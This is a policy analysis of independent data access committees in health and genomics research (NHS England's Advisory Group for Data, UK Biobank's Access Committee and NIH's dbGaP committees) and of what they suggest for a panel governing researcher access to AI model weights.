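# Independent data access committees in health and genomics research, and what they offer a panel for AI model weights

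## What data access committees do

A data access committee (DAC) reviews researchers' requests to use sensitive data, mostly health records and genetic sequences. Some committees approve or refuse requests themselves, and others advise whoever decides. The data holder is the organisation that keeps the data and can release it, such as a health service, a charity, a government agency or sometimes the laboratory that collected it. The scientists who ran a study used to decide for themselves who else could see its results. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing*, report that committees have been taking over that job, though unevenly. They looked up 212 committees listed in the European Genome-phenome Archive, a large public database, and for most of them found only a contact person's details.

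Three arrangements are large and well documented enough to compare. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, takes advice on uses of patient data from its Advisory Group for Data (AGD). NHS England's *Who the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) are and what they do* describes the group as building on an earlier body, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD). UK Biobank, a charity holding health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, runs its own access process under its board. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, committees of federal employees decide on requests for data from the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which stores human genetic studies.

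All three hold data that would reveal too much if anyone could download them, but that people other than the original collectors could put to good use. Removing names gives only partial protection. Cheah and Piasecki (2020), in *Data Access Committees*, note that data scientists have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous records by linking them with other public data. They concede that evidence of resulting harm to individuals is scarce, and they worry more about groups. An employer or insurer could use findings about an ethnic minority, a district or people with a disease against everyone in that group. But sharing data also lets a second team check the first team's results, test a new hypothesis or plan a better study without recruiting new patients.

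A data access committee reviews requests to reuse existing data, whereas a research ethics committee reviews whether a new study treats its participants properly. Cheah and Piasecki think data access committees should apply a less demanding standard than ethics committees, approving reuse if it has even minimal social value and poses minimal risk. In practice the two kinds of review overlap. For some dbGaP datasets, for example, the applicant's local ethics board must approve the project first.

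### The life of a request

NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) restricts applications for dbGaP datasets to permanent employees at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. Doctoral students can't apply but can work on the project, and the applicant must supervise the other users and answer for them. The data access request names the datasets and the people who will use them, and describes the research aims, study design and analysis plan. It also explains how the project fits the data use limitations, which restrict the research a dataset may be used for. According to NCBI, the NIH centre that oversees dbGaP, these limitations come from the wording of each study's consent materials, so they vary. For example, one group of volunteers may have agreed to any health research, and another only to research on a single disease.

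The request then goes to the university's signing official, who has legal authority to bind the institution. Nobody may fill two of the key roles at once, and NIH rejects applications from private email addresses. Together, these rules establish that the applicant is a real person with the backing of a real institution. A collaborator at another university normally files a separate request with the same title and research description.

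The request then goes to the DAC assigned to the dataset, which compares the proposed use with the dataset's limitations and may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or the work might stigmatise a group. The DAC can approve the request, return it for revision, or reject it with a reason. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* lists the usual reasons for rejection: an inadequate letter from the ethics board, a research plan that does not match the limitations, or investigators who have named themselves as their own signing official. Scientific merit plays little part in the decision. European practice differs. *Access Governance for Biobanks* (Kaye, Briceño Moraia and colleagues, 2016) compared five biobanks in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK and found that all five consider scientific merit.

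A contract called a data use agreement binds the institution to the terms of access. At NIH, both the applicant and the signing official sign it as part of the request. UK Biobank approves the application first, then sends a bill and its version of the contract, called a Material Transfer Agreement. It opens the data once it has the payment and the signatures.

Researchers may then download a copy of the data, or they may have to work inside a secure research environment, a controlled computing platform where they can analyse the data but not take them away. Well-equipped platforms also have output checking, in which a person or program inspects files before they leave. If the team changes or wants another dataset, the applicant files an amendment. Under the NIH agreement, a use outside the original description needs a new request.

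NIH approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the applicant reports publications, progress, any breach of the terms and any intellectual property from the data, and NIH verifies the applicant and the signing official again. To close the project, the applicant files a similar report, and the applicant and the institution certify that they have destroyed every copy. The committee mostly has to rely on their word. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry doubted that robust oversight after approval was feasible, because data suppliers are distant from data users and few committees have the expertise to judge another institution's computer security.

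### Careless release and self-interested withholding

In April 2026 sellers in China offered de-identified UK Biobank data (records stripped of names and other direct identifiers) on a consumer website. The charity's investigation, published that June (UK Biobank, 2026), traced the listings to projects it had approved. It believes that nobody bought the data. A committee's approval of a project does not guarantee that only approved researchers will use the data. In two of the three cases, according to the lead investigators, the person who exported the data was not on the approved project and had got in through a colleague's account.

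A less publicized danger is that a data holder can withhold data that others ought to have and give privacy as the reason. *Controlled Access under Review* (Shabani, Dyke and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in genetics, where the researchers who produced a dataset often make up most of the committee that controls it. These researchers have spent years on the work and want credit for it, and they may have to decide on a rival's request before they have published their own results. The article cites a national survey that documented data withholding among academic geneticists, even after publication, though the survey did not test whether they used committees to do it.

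Data producers know what participants worried about, and participants may trust them more than a stranger, so Shabani and colleagues do not insist on excluding them from access committees. They recommend that a central body take over the review where it can, as at dbGaP. Elsewhere they suggest a second tier: the working committee keeps handling requests, while an independent steering committee sets guidelines, watches for arbitrary decisions and hears appeals. An ombudsman could do the same job where no such committee exists. Shabani and colleagues also want a public log of approved and declined requests and of security incidents.

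Cheah and Piasecki, by contrast, favor committees that belong to the institution. They argue that shared data can embarrass the people who collected them, and that an institution will be more willing to share if it has the final say. An institutional committee also answers to the institution and its research participants, whereas they find it unclear whom an independent committee answers to. Yet they too want some independent members, to prevent what they call "data hoarding".

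Neither article measures whether independent committees release more data, or release it more safely. The value of independence seems to depend largely on whether the data holder can refuse to share at all. If it can, Cheah and Piasecki have a point, because an outside committee with real power might deter it from sharing. That risk no longer applies when a funder or a law requires the holder to share, but the conflict of interest remains.

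### Four features, and what "independent" means

Data access committees can be compared on four features. Membership covers who sits on the committee and their expertise. Lay representation means having members whose job is to bring a public or patient view rather than professional expertise; among the biobanks that Kaye and colleagues studied, the public often had no seat. Decision records are whatever the committee writes down and publishes about requests, such as minutes, reasons, conditions, registers and counts. The fourth feature, independence from the data holder, has to be assessed in separate respects, because a committee can be independent in some but not others.

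Appointment covers who picks the members and who can remove them. Employment covers who pays their salaries, and a member is called independent here if the data holder does not employ them. Funding is the committee's own budget, which a holder could cut severely without interfering directly in any decision. The secretariat is the staff who prepare the papers, draft the minutes and often sort the requests. If they work for the holder, the holder has a good deal of influence over what the committee sees. A deciding committee has the final say, whereas the holder may decline to follow an advisory committee's advice.

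The three arrangements differ in how independent the reviewers are and in who makes the decision. The government's statutory guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023), requires most members of NHS England's group to be independent. The group's chair, Fistein, stresses in *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* that the independent members hold no job with NHS England. But the group only advises NHS England, which makes the decisions. The dbGaP committees make the decisions themselves, and the scientists who produced the data have no part in the review, but the reviewers are employees of the same government whose agency holds the database. At UK Biobank, the board keeps overall responsibility for access decisions.

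An outside committee can also make the final decision on access. *‘Pop-Up’ Governance* describes how UK10K, a British sequencing project, sent outside applications for its data to a committee that the Wellcome Trust already ran. That committee had no stake in UK10K and formally approved access.

A committee is one of several safeguards, which UK data holders often sort using the Five Safes, a scheme that grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics. Data holders must consider five questions together: whether the project is appropriate, whether the people are trustworthy, whether the data themselves could identify someone, whether the setting prevents misuse, and whether the results that leave it could reveal anyone's identity. They sometimes interpret these differently. The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework?* defines "safe outputs" as screened and approved results,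 while UK Biobank took the term to mean reviewing researchers' publications, and its platform had no check on outgoing files when the 2026 breach happened.

### Why model weights raise the same question

An AI language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. The developer's computers adjust these numbers during training until the model predicts text well, and the finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough computing power can use the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and let outsiders type questions into a chat window.

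A chat window is enough for some research, such as showing that a model can do a certain thing at least once, which takes only one transcript. It is not enough for much other research, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. First, the model changes, sometimes without notice. The paper cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Second, the researcher is using a whole product, which includes hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a search engine as well as the model, and cannot tell which part produced an answer. Third, the chat window returns only text. A doctor who wanted to know how confident a model was in a diagnosis would need the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives,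 and asking the model to state them in words is no substitute.

In principle, a developer could fix some of this by keeping old versions available and removing the wrapping. But Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research on a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a closed model, and that even having the weights is sometimes not enough without the training data or code.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names theft of intellectual property and misuse of the models as reasons for developers to limit access, and treats balancing these concerns against outside research as an unsolved problem. Developers could allow some research without handing over a copy of the model. *Structured access* (2022) outlines two such arrangements. In one, a researcher sends an analysis tool to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns the results. In the other, approved,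 trustworthy researchers get deeper access through a cloud service and promise not to pass on anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

Someone has to approve requests for access to model weights. A developer that does this alone has the same conflicts of interest the geneticists had: it made the model, it competes with others who want the weights, and an outsider's findings might embarrass it. A weight access panel, a committee that would decide which outside researchers may work with the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), would face the same choices about members, independence and records as a health data committee. Health data committees rely heavily on consent forms to set limits on permitted research. Model weights come with no consent forms, so the panel would have to base its limits on something else.

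### What each kind of evidence can show

Governing rules are the easiest evidence to find. They establish who may sit on a committee and what it may do, but a rule requiring published minutes does not prove that anyone published them. Decision records show how a committee handled actual requests, as far as the minutes recorded it, but they do not cover researchers who gave up before applying.

*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 35 committee members, 71% of whom said that serving on the committee was not part of their job description. This percentage is a poor guide to committees in general because the sample was small and some respondents were recruited from a working group that three of the researchers led.

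Known breaches show which safeguard failed and how the data holder responded, but they can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail, because some breaches may never be discovered. UK Biobank, for example, learned of the first listing in 2026 through an email from a researcher who asked to remain anonymous.

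## The governing rules of NHS England's advisory group

### From the Partridge review to IGARD

Between April 2005 and March 2013, a public body called the NHS Information Centre collected health records in England and passed some of them to universities, companies and other parts of government. Actuaries were among the recipients, and when this became public, many people believed that insurers could easily look up their medical records. In March 2014, the board of the Centre's successor, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (renamed NHS Digital in 2016), asked one of its non-executive directors, Sir Nick Partridge, to review the releases.

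*Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014), published that June, covered 3,059 releases. For two of them, nobody could establish who had received the data. The accountancy firm PwC sampled the hospital data releases that a contractor handled between 2005 and 2009, and could not confirm that the proper committee had authorised any release in the sample. Nine research studies were still receiving death records without a legal clearance they needed, and they lost access while they applied for it. PwC found no wrongdoing by staff, and no patient had complained of a breach. But the processes were so disjointed and the records so incomplete that Partridge could not tell whether every release had served a proper purpose.

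Partridge's nine recommendations include publishing decisions, auditing the recipients, and providing a technical way for outsiders to use the data without being sent a copy. Partridge did not recommend an independent committee.

The Information Centre had already set up the Data Access Advisory Group (DAAG) in September 2010, with four members and an executive director as chair, to advise on sensitive hospital and mental health data. NHS Digital's *Data Access Advisory Group (DAAG) Closure Report* (2017) attributes the group's relaunch as a larger and more independent body partly to the Partridge review. It also dates the relaunch to April 2014, two months before Partridge reported, so either the board started before it had the findings or the dates are imprecise. In its response to the review, summarised in HSCIC's *Review of data releases made by the NHS Information Centre*, the board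 promised seats for patient and public representatives. DAAG gained outside members and, in February 2016, an independent chair, but some of its members were NHS Digital staff.

In the summer of 2015 NHS Digital consulted the public on going further. Respondents wanted members, including lay people, who did not work for NHS Digital and were appointed through an open process. DAAG met for the last time on 31 January 2017, and the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) replaced it the next day, with no NHS Digital staff among its members. A spokesperson quoted in UKAuthority's *IGARD takes over from DAAG with a brief to improve accountability* said IGARD would scrutinise all the data NHS Digital gave out.

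Many respondents to the consultation complained instead that NHS Digital had become too risk-averse. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS Digital data review May 2019 update* (2019), universities, research institutes and government departments had found health data particularly hard to get since 2014, largely because of the processes that followed Partridge's review. The regulator accepted that the review had exposed practices that justified a tougher approach.

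### The merger with NHS England

IGARD held its last meeting on 26 January 2023, and on 1 February NHS Digital merged into NHS England. Until then, NHS England got patient data from NHS Digital. After the merger, one organisation held the data, used them for its own planning and decided who else could have them.

A review by Laura Wade-Gery recommended the merger in November 2021. In its guide to the change, NHS England argued that the merger would cut duplication and bring the people who analyse data closer to the people who improve services.

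An organisation that both guards data and wants to use them has a reason to review its own requests leniently. To address this, NHS England put the two jobs in separate directorates. The chief delivery officer became the Senior Information Risk Owner (SIRO), the executive accountable for how the organisation handles information risk, while the Transformation Directorate led on using the data. NHS England also promised to keep the existing rules for collecting and sharing data, and to publish details of its own data use.

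The Department of Health and Social Care published statutory guidance on 23 May 2023, almost four months after the merger. Under this guidance, NHS England must review its own staff's requests for identifiable data as rigorously as outside requests, and it should take the advisory group's advice on the procedure.

IGARD's members complained that they had hardly had a say in the draft guidance. HTN's *Government publishes draft guidance on NHS protection of patient data* (2023) reported that the draft provided for a data advisory group with independent advisers, so the members were commenting on the body that would replace their own. The department told a House of Lords committee that it had shared the draft with IGARD for its views. In NHS Digital's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 26 January 2023* (2023), the members said that they had received the draft on 18 January with two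 days to respond, and they worried that the Lords now had the wrong impression.

On 25 January 2023 the health minister Lord Markham assured the Lords that the transfer would not weaken existing protections. That July, NHS England's Data, Digital and Technology Committee concluded that the new advisory group needed an audit, to ensure that its decisions "are proportionate and are not unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation". A peer later asked how this fitted with Lord Markham's assurance. The Department of Health and Social Care replied that the group was central to keeping the protections as strong as before, and that it did not intend to set criteria beyond those in the guidance. The reply did not mention the audit. It is reasonable to check whether a committee is proportionate, but NHS England wanted this check on a group that could slow down its own plans.

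### A year without terms of reference

The new body, the Advisory Group for Data (AGD), met throughout this time without agreed terms of reference. The minutes for 1 February 2024, exactly a year after the merger, open with a proposal from the SIRO's representative on how to run the meeting (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2024). Kirsty Irvine, who had chaired IGARD, would chair. NHS England would publish the minutes and the advice. Its staff would join the discussion but would not formally count towards any consensus, and the minutes would list nobody as a "member". Nobody objected. Irvine could attend only some of the items. The group had no final rules to consult, and agreed that it was quorate for all of them.

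The terms were still outstanding in NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2024) for 14 March. The *AGD minutes* (2024) for 21 March describe that day's meeting as arranged before the terms were settled, so the terms were probably agreed in the week between. By then, the group had been advising on patient data for more than 13 months.

The rules were delayed even though drafts existed. The Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that NHS England had sought views from the department, the National Data Guardian (an independent adviser on the use of patients' information), IGARD, the interim group and NHS England's own Cyber Security and Risk Committee. The list includes no patient organisation or doctors' body. In January 2024 the interim group asked to see the next draft before it went any further. When a peer asked what the government had done about this, the department answered that it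 had not discussed the group's concerns about the draft with NHS England.

### Who sits on the group

The new terms made three NHS England staff full members of a group that had been wholly independent under IGARD. This partly restored the older arrangement under DAAG, which had also mixed staff with outsiders.

According to NHS England's *Roles and responsibilities of Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members*, one of the three represents the Caldicott Guardian, who is responsible for patient confidentiality, and another represents the Data Protection Officer, who monitors compliance with data protection law. The third represents the Chief Data and Analytics Officer, whose staff prepare the applications that the group reviews. Michael Chapman held this seat in April 2026, and the February 2024 minutes list him as NHS England's director of data access.

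The other members are independent, including the chair and up to two deputies, whom the group agrees on each year. They serve as individuals and don't represent an employer or a professional body. Specialist members bring expertise in a discipline such as ethics or general practice. Lay members have experience as a patient, research participant or unpaid carer, or a background in public engagement and advocacy, so a lay member may well be a professional in that field.

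IGARD started in 2017 with a chair, six specialists and three lay members, according to HTN's *NHS Digital launches IGARD*. The table shows who attended its last meeting and how AGD's membership has changed since. The later figures come from the February 2024 minutes, the 26 June 2025 minutes (NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2025) and NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members*, a list last edited in April 2026.

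| Role | IGARD, January 2023 | AGD, February 2024 | AGD, June 2025 | AGD, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lay | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ethics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GP | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other clinician | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Academic or statistician | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information governance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All independent** | **9** | **10** | **6** | **8** |
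| NHS England staff | 0 | 3, not yet members | 3 | 3 |

Between February 2024 and June 2025, the number of independent members fell from ten to six, and all three GPs left. Under the statutory guidance, the independent members should include practising clinicians from both general practice and hospitals. In June 2025 they included neither, and the only doctor at the 26 June meeting attended on behalf of NHS England's Caldicott Guardian.

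NHS England recruits independent members by open advertisement. *Independent Chair*, its February 2025 notice, offered £39,920 for a minimum of 80 days a year, or about £500 a day. The group meets online every Thursday and in person in Leeds at least twice a year.

The advertised contract makes the chair an employee of NHS England "for tax reasons", and the chair must complete its mandatory training and follow its conduct policy. NHS England pays the independent members, although they have no other substantive job there. It also employs the secretariat, which sits in its directorate for privacy, transparency and trust. NHS England therefore controls the group's recruitment, pay and administrative support.

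### What advisory status means

IGARD had no basis in statute. NHS Digital made the decisions. When it went against IGARD's advice, its Senior Information Risk Owner (SIRO) told the group, which noted this in its published minutes.

AGD's position is a little stronger. By law NHS England must "have regard" to the statutory guidance, meaning it must take the guidance into account but is not strictly bound by it. Under the guidance, NHS England should set up a data advisory group and seek its advice on specific requests, but the guidance contains no instruction to accept that advice. The group is accountable to the SIRO and addresses its comments to the SIRO.

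The advice of another committee, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, has more legal weight. The Health Research Authority's *CAG advice to NHS England* explains that the Care Act 2014 requires NHS England to have regard to this committee's advice. For the advisory group that reads the applications, NHS England only has to have regard to guidance recommending that it seek advice. But the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers general issues arising from NHS England's releases, not individual cases.

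The guidance also says that NHS England should publish the group's minutes, with at least a summary of its advice on each request. The minutes should record a member's disagreement with the rest if that member wants it on record. A sizeable exception lets NHS England withhold anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, and the guidance gives the example of a "safe space" in which to take advice before making a decision. The board or one of its sub-committees must approve the terms of reference, after NHS England has consulted the department and the National Data Guardian.

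NHS England may also consult independent members individually. It should check that the member has the right expertise and be open about having consulted them. This is quicker than waiting for a Thursday meeting, and early advice from a specialist can save an applicant months. Individual consultation also lets NHS England choose which independent member to ask, and the requirement for an independent majority has no effect when only one person advises.

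### Requests that skip the group

Most requests don't need a full committee. In May 2019 NHS Digital introduced "precedents", descriptions of routine cases that experienced staff could approve themselves if the application also met published standards, such as those on security and legal basis. Staff could not use a precedent for a new application, a substantial change to an old one, an applicant's first request after a serious breach, or an application that IGARD had declined to recommend.

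One precedent had no such exclusions. The SIRO could approve any application without IGARD, and IGARD would hear about it at its next meeting. The SIRO sometimes asked for IGARD's views first, but did not have to. So IGARD, whose advice could always be rejected, might not get to give any before the decision was final.

Between March 2020 and December 2022, IGARD reviewed 191 applications that NHS Digital staff had already approved on a precedent, without consulting it. These were about 15% of the total, which implies that staff approved nearly 1,300 this way in under three years. NHS Digital's closure report on IGARD, attached to the minutes of IGARD's last meeting, says that staff had applied the precedent wrongly in 52 of the 191, or 27%, and that reviewers reported significant issues in 85%. The secretariat picked the applications at random, so they should be fairly typical. However, IGARD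 was judging a system that took work away from it, and "significant issues" could cover anything from a missing legal basis to an unclear description. The 27% is the more useful figure, because whether an application fits a precedent is a narrower question. IGARD partly blamed the problems on NHS Digital's trouble in hiring and keeping experienced staff.

AGD inherited the system. Under the statutory guidance, it should concentrate on complex, novel or contentious requests, and the department expects even these to become rarer as the group agrees more precedents. The group has sometimes volunteered to review less. In February 2024, its independent advisers said they needed to review only contentious new uses of a system for identifying groups of patients. But in June 2025, the group advised against a precedent for extending England's electronic prescription service to other jurisdictions,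 because each jurisdiction has its own legal arrangements.

The SIRO still approves some requests before the group sees them, including one in the June 2025 minutes. The same minutes record a complaint that AGD had been using the precedents as an interim arrangement since February 2023 and was still waiting for the permanent risk framework that NHS England had said it was developing. AGD had also sent NHS England a review of its terms of reference in March 2025, and three months later it was asking whether anyone had considered the review.

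### Three against three

AGD's terms of reference contain two attendance rules that can conflict. The first is a quorum of at least five members, including at least three independent members and two of the three from NHS England, with a representative of the SIRO also present. The second is that the majority of the members involved in any meeting "should" be independent.

With the minimum quorum of three independent members and two staff, the independent members have a majority of one. If the third staff member also attends, the meeting still has a quorum, but the independent members lose their majority unless a fourth independent member attends. The independent members can't form a quorum on their own, however many attend.

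| Independent members | NHS England members | Quorum, if the SIRO's representative attends | Independent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes, 3 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No, 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes, 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 1 | No | Yes, 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 | No | Yes, 3 of 3 |

Every row except the first describes some part of the meeting on 26 June 2025. It began with three independent members and three from NHS England, because the other independents were unavailable. The SIRO's representative proposed that one NHS England member stand aside in any vote, leaving three independents and two staff. The group agreed and declared itself quorate. Irvine arrived partway through the first substantive item, which restored the independent majority.

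The minutes record no vote on that item, so nobody had to stand aside. The arrangement would have protected the independent members in a vote, but the group normally discusses a paper and agrees on comments, and all three staff could take part in that. The independent majority is most useful when the data holder is making the request, and this item was NHS England's own plan to collect and link data from the national screening programmes. The group supported the plan and asked for clearer information for patients. Nothing in the minutes suggests that a fourth independent member would have changed the outcome.

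Later in the day, the group considered six requests from outside organisations and lacked a quorum for three of them because staff were missing. For one, the SIRO's representative was away for part of the discussion. For another, only one NHS England member stayed to the end, and for the last there were none. The terms allow the chair and the SIRO's representative to continue without a quorum in "exceptional circumstances" if the minutes record this, and they used this clause for all three requests.

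This gives NHS England formal power over the group. If two of NHS England's three members stay away, there is no quorum, and the waiver needs the agreement of another NHS England official. In practice, NHS England let the independent members proceed. On 5 June, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) minutes, one of the NHS England members missed an item and a half, but the two who remained were enough for a quorum. Clashing diaries seem a likelier explanation for both meetings than an attempt to control the advice. One day's minutes can't show how often the independent members lose their majority, and on 26 June those present suggested an annual count of the meetings where this happens. Having eight independent members instead of six should make it less common.

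### The case for putting staff on the group

Fistein, the group's chair since early 2026, argues that a request can look different to a doctor, a lawyer, a statistician and someone whose own records are in the data, and that the group is valuable because these people consider the same case together. Staff add knowledge of how NHS England's systems work. In February 2024, for example, the data and analytics representative warned that the last phase of one emergency planning project looked like "scope creep", and the SIRO's representative spotted that a university might be able to re-identify patients. IGARD usually saw an application at the end of the process, after the applicant had worked on it for months, and in a farewell message Irvine called for earlier involvement and closer working with the data access staff.

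These are reasons for having NHS England staff in the room, but they were already there during the transitional year, when they spoke freely without counting towards the consensus. It is less clear what the group gained by making them members. Membership gives NHS England no extra power over who gets data, because it makes the decision anyway. It does give NHS England a share in the advice, which under IGARD came only from outsiders. NHS England's own representatives now help to form the view that the public reads as "AGD were supportive".

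The minutes partly make up for this, because they often attribute comments to "the independent members" and a dissenter can ask for the disagreement to be mentioned. But both depend on someone acting each time, whereas IGARD's membership automatically kept independent views separate.

### The 2026 changes

Fistein, whose background is in medicine, law and information governance, was one of IGARD's first specialist members in 2017. A surgeon, a GP and an academic researcher joined as new independent members at the same time. Together they filled the clinical gap the group had in 2025.

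In June 2026, Fistein expected NHS England's responsibilities for data to pass to the Department of Health and Social Care, with AGD continuing its work through the change. The present rules do not fit that arrangement well, because they are guidance from the Secretary of State to a separate organisation, which must have regard to it and must consult the department before changing the group's terms. If the department becomes the data holder, the Secretary of State will be giving guidance to the department's own officials, and the department will be consulting itself, unless new legislation puts someone else in that position.

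## The governing rules of UK Biobank's access process

NHS England can reject its advisory group's advice, but it should at least hear from outsiders before deciding contentious requests. UK Biobank makes the decision itself and does most of the review. Its staff approve most applications, and the hard cases go to the Access Committee, a committee of the charity's board.

UK Biobank has a general approval from a research ethics committee that covers almost all work on its data, so researchers don't normally seek their own approval and outside ethics committees rarely see individual projects. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) confirms that UK Biobank itself then grants access, and that it must follow its vetting process as a condition of the approval. The ethics committee was due to review this approval in April 2026, the month UK Biobank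 data appeared for sale online, but UK Biobank asked for and received a six-month extension.

### A short test with a broad reach

UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) restricts use of the data to bona fide researchers doing health-related research that is in the public interest. This principle has not changed since UK Biobank opened to researchers in March 2012. It applies equally to universities, charities, governments and companies, in Britain or abroad.

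UK Biobank's volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, when nobody could predict which studies would use their data decades later, so they consented to health research in general. UK Biobank's access test is therefore also broad, and its reviewers, unlike the dbGaP committees, apply the same standard to every application.

The vaguest part of the test is "public interest". *UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council* (Laurie, Hunt and Richards, 2009) describes the early work of the council that then monitored the charity. The council was so unsure how the term applied to a biobank that it commissioned a study of its meaning. For doubtful projects, it also had the more concrete question of whether a reasonable participant would have expected this use when giving consent.

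### What the staff check

An annex to the report UK Biobank published in June 2026, after the sale listings, describes how access works. An institution must show a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that complies with international regulations and is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Researchers must belong to a recognised research organisation. Staff check institutions and individuals with sanctions-screening software, and UK Biobank has discussed certain categories of applicant with the government's research-security advisers. Each researcher also registers with a CV and a list of publications, which staff aim to review within five days.

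The application includes a summary in plain English, the names of everyone on the project, and a description of the research aims, methods and expected benefit to public health. One staff team checks that the application is accurate and complete. Another, the Scientific Team, judges whether it meets the access test.

UK Biobank's *Completing your data access application form* promises a thorough scientific review, but the procedures suggest a fairly light one. Staff ask whether the project is feasible with the data available, and they question the science only if the proposal is "potentially untenable, absurd or unethical". Kaye and colleagues counted UK Biobank among the biobanks that consider scientific merit, but these rules set a low bar for it.

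Staff can approve a data application or send it back for changes, but they can't refuse it. They can also pass it to the Access Committee, either with a recommendation to refuse it or because it raises something unusual, contentious or novel. The committee receives a list of staff-approved applications for information, and members can query them.

The committee therefore examines refusals more closely than approvals. This is a sensible guard against data hoarding, because no single member of staff can reject a project. It does less to prevent careless release, because staff decide which projects are contentious, and the committee sees a project they wrongly consider routine only as an entry on a list.

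An applicant who faces refusal has three months to ask for reconsideration. The Access Committee or the board looks at the application again and may take expert advice. If the answer is still no, the applicant normally has to wait a year before submitting the same proposal. The procedures provide no appeal to anyone outside UK Biobank.

### The contract and the yearly report

A successful applicant has 90 days to pay the fee and sign the Material Transfer Agreement. UK Biobank refuses to negotiate the agreement, on the grounds that everyone should get the same terms. The institution signs it and is responsible for its researchers, and each collaborating institution signs too. The lead researcher only acknowledges the agreement and has no direct liability under it.

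The contract forbids researchers from trying to identify participants and from selling or passing on the data. They must make reasonable efforts to publish their findings within six months of finishing, and must return their results so that others can use them. UK Biobank sees publications two weeks in advance but has no right to approve them, so it can't use the contract to block an embarrassing finding. It claims no share in inventions. If someone uses a patent to restrict research or health care unreasonably, UK Biobank can demand a licence, though as of 2022 it had never done so.

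Projects run for at least three years, compared with at most one year at NIH. UK Biobank can extend them repeatedly, by up to three years at a time. But each institution must report every year, confirming that the people using the data have registered, naming any outside data processors, and declaring that it is complying with the contract. An institution that fails to report can lose access.

The annex describes these declarations as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, but they are annual. Staff carry out the more useful check themselves. They compare a project's publications and patents with its approved scope, and see whether the authors include the registered researchers. If something doesn't match, they ask the institution to explain.

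This comparison can detect unapproved work only if the team publishes it, so it misses uses such as the 2026 sale listings or a company's internal analysis. UK Biobank acknowledges that some researchers have gone beyond their approved scope. Some did other health research, some did work that wasn't health research, and some did work that counted as legitimate health research in their own country but that the contract disallowed. The annex doesn't give the number of cases of each kind.

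### From a stated question to exploratory research

In UK Biobank's early years, an applicant stated a question in advance and received the data needed to answer it, an approach UK Biobank calls "hypothesis-testing". For example, a team that wanted to know whether coffee affects the risk of Parkinson's disease might have asked for records of diet, smoking and diagnoses.

The Access Committee changed the policy in 2016–17, when UK Biobank was producing genetic data on its participants. Geneticists often scan the whole genome for links with a disease without having a particular gene in mind, and the old approach suited this work badly. Under the new "hypothesis-generating" approach, researchers could get broad datasets for exploratory analysis.

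The 2022 procedures still limit how broad a project can be: "An application to study anything about everything will not be successful." But applicants need only a definable scope, not a hypothesis, and most researchers ask for data on all participants. UK Biobank can also extend the scope later if the new work is consistent with the original project.

UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* for 2024–25 shows that researchers started 133 new projects in 2017, 266 in 2018 and 1,391 in 2025. UK Biobank noticed a substantial rise in applications from abroad after the change, especially from the United States. The new genetic data would probably have attracted many of these researchers anyway, so the policy can't explain the whole increase.

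The change also altered what approval meant. Under the old approach, a reviewer could ask whether the team needed each kind of data to answer its question, and a team that then wanted to study something else would often have lacked the data. Approval now lets a team explore a whole field using much of the resource. Whether the team keeps to the approved purpose depends mostly on the researchers' honesty and on the later comparison with their publications. That comparison is also a weaker check than before, because fewer publications fall outside a broad scope.

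The change had a good scientific reason, because a search without a hypothesis can find a connection that nobody would have thought to ask about. But it made controls after approval more important, and UK Biobank kept letting researchers download most of the data for about seven more years.

### Who sits on the Access Committee

Under the original rules, in UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011), the committee's chair was a non-scientist board member with a background in law or ethics. Three other board members provided scientific expertise. The chair was a lawyer when Kaye and colleagues studied the committee.

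The current terms of reference, from UK Biobank (2025), require the committee to include at least two of the charity's directors and allow up to four external members. The board appoints the chair and all other members for renewable terms of up to three years. The chair no longer has to be a non-scientist. The current chair, Sir Michael Ferguson, is a biochemist at the University of Dundee and a governor of Wellcome, one of UK Biobank's main funders. UK Biobank lists the other members' institutions as the universities of Exeter and Pennsylvania, Imperial College London, the Wellcome Sanger Institute and the Institute of Translational Genomics.

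The external seats make the committee more independent than it was in 2011, when all its members came from the board. However, its quorum is two and neither member has to be external, so two directors could decide alone. If the members disagree, the application goes to the full board. The committee's minutes also go to the board, and the terms do not require UK Biobank to publish them.

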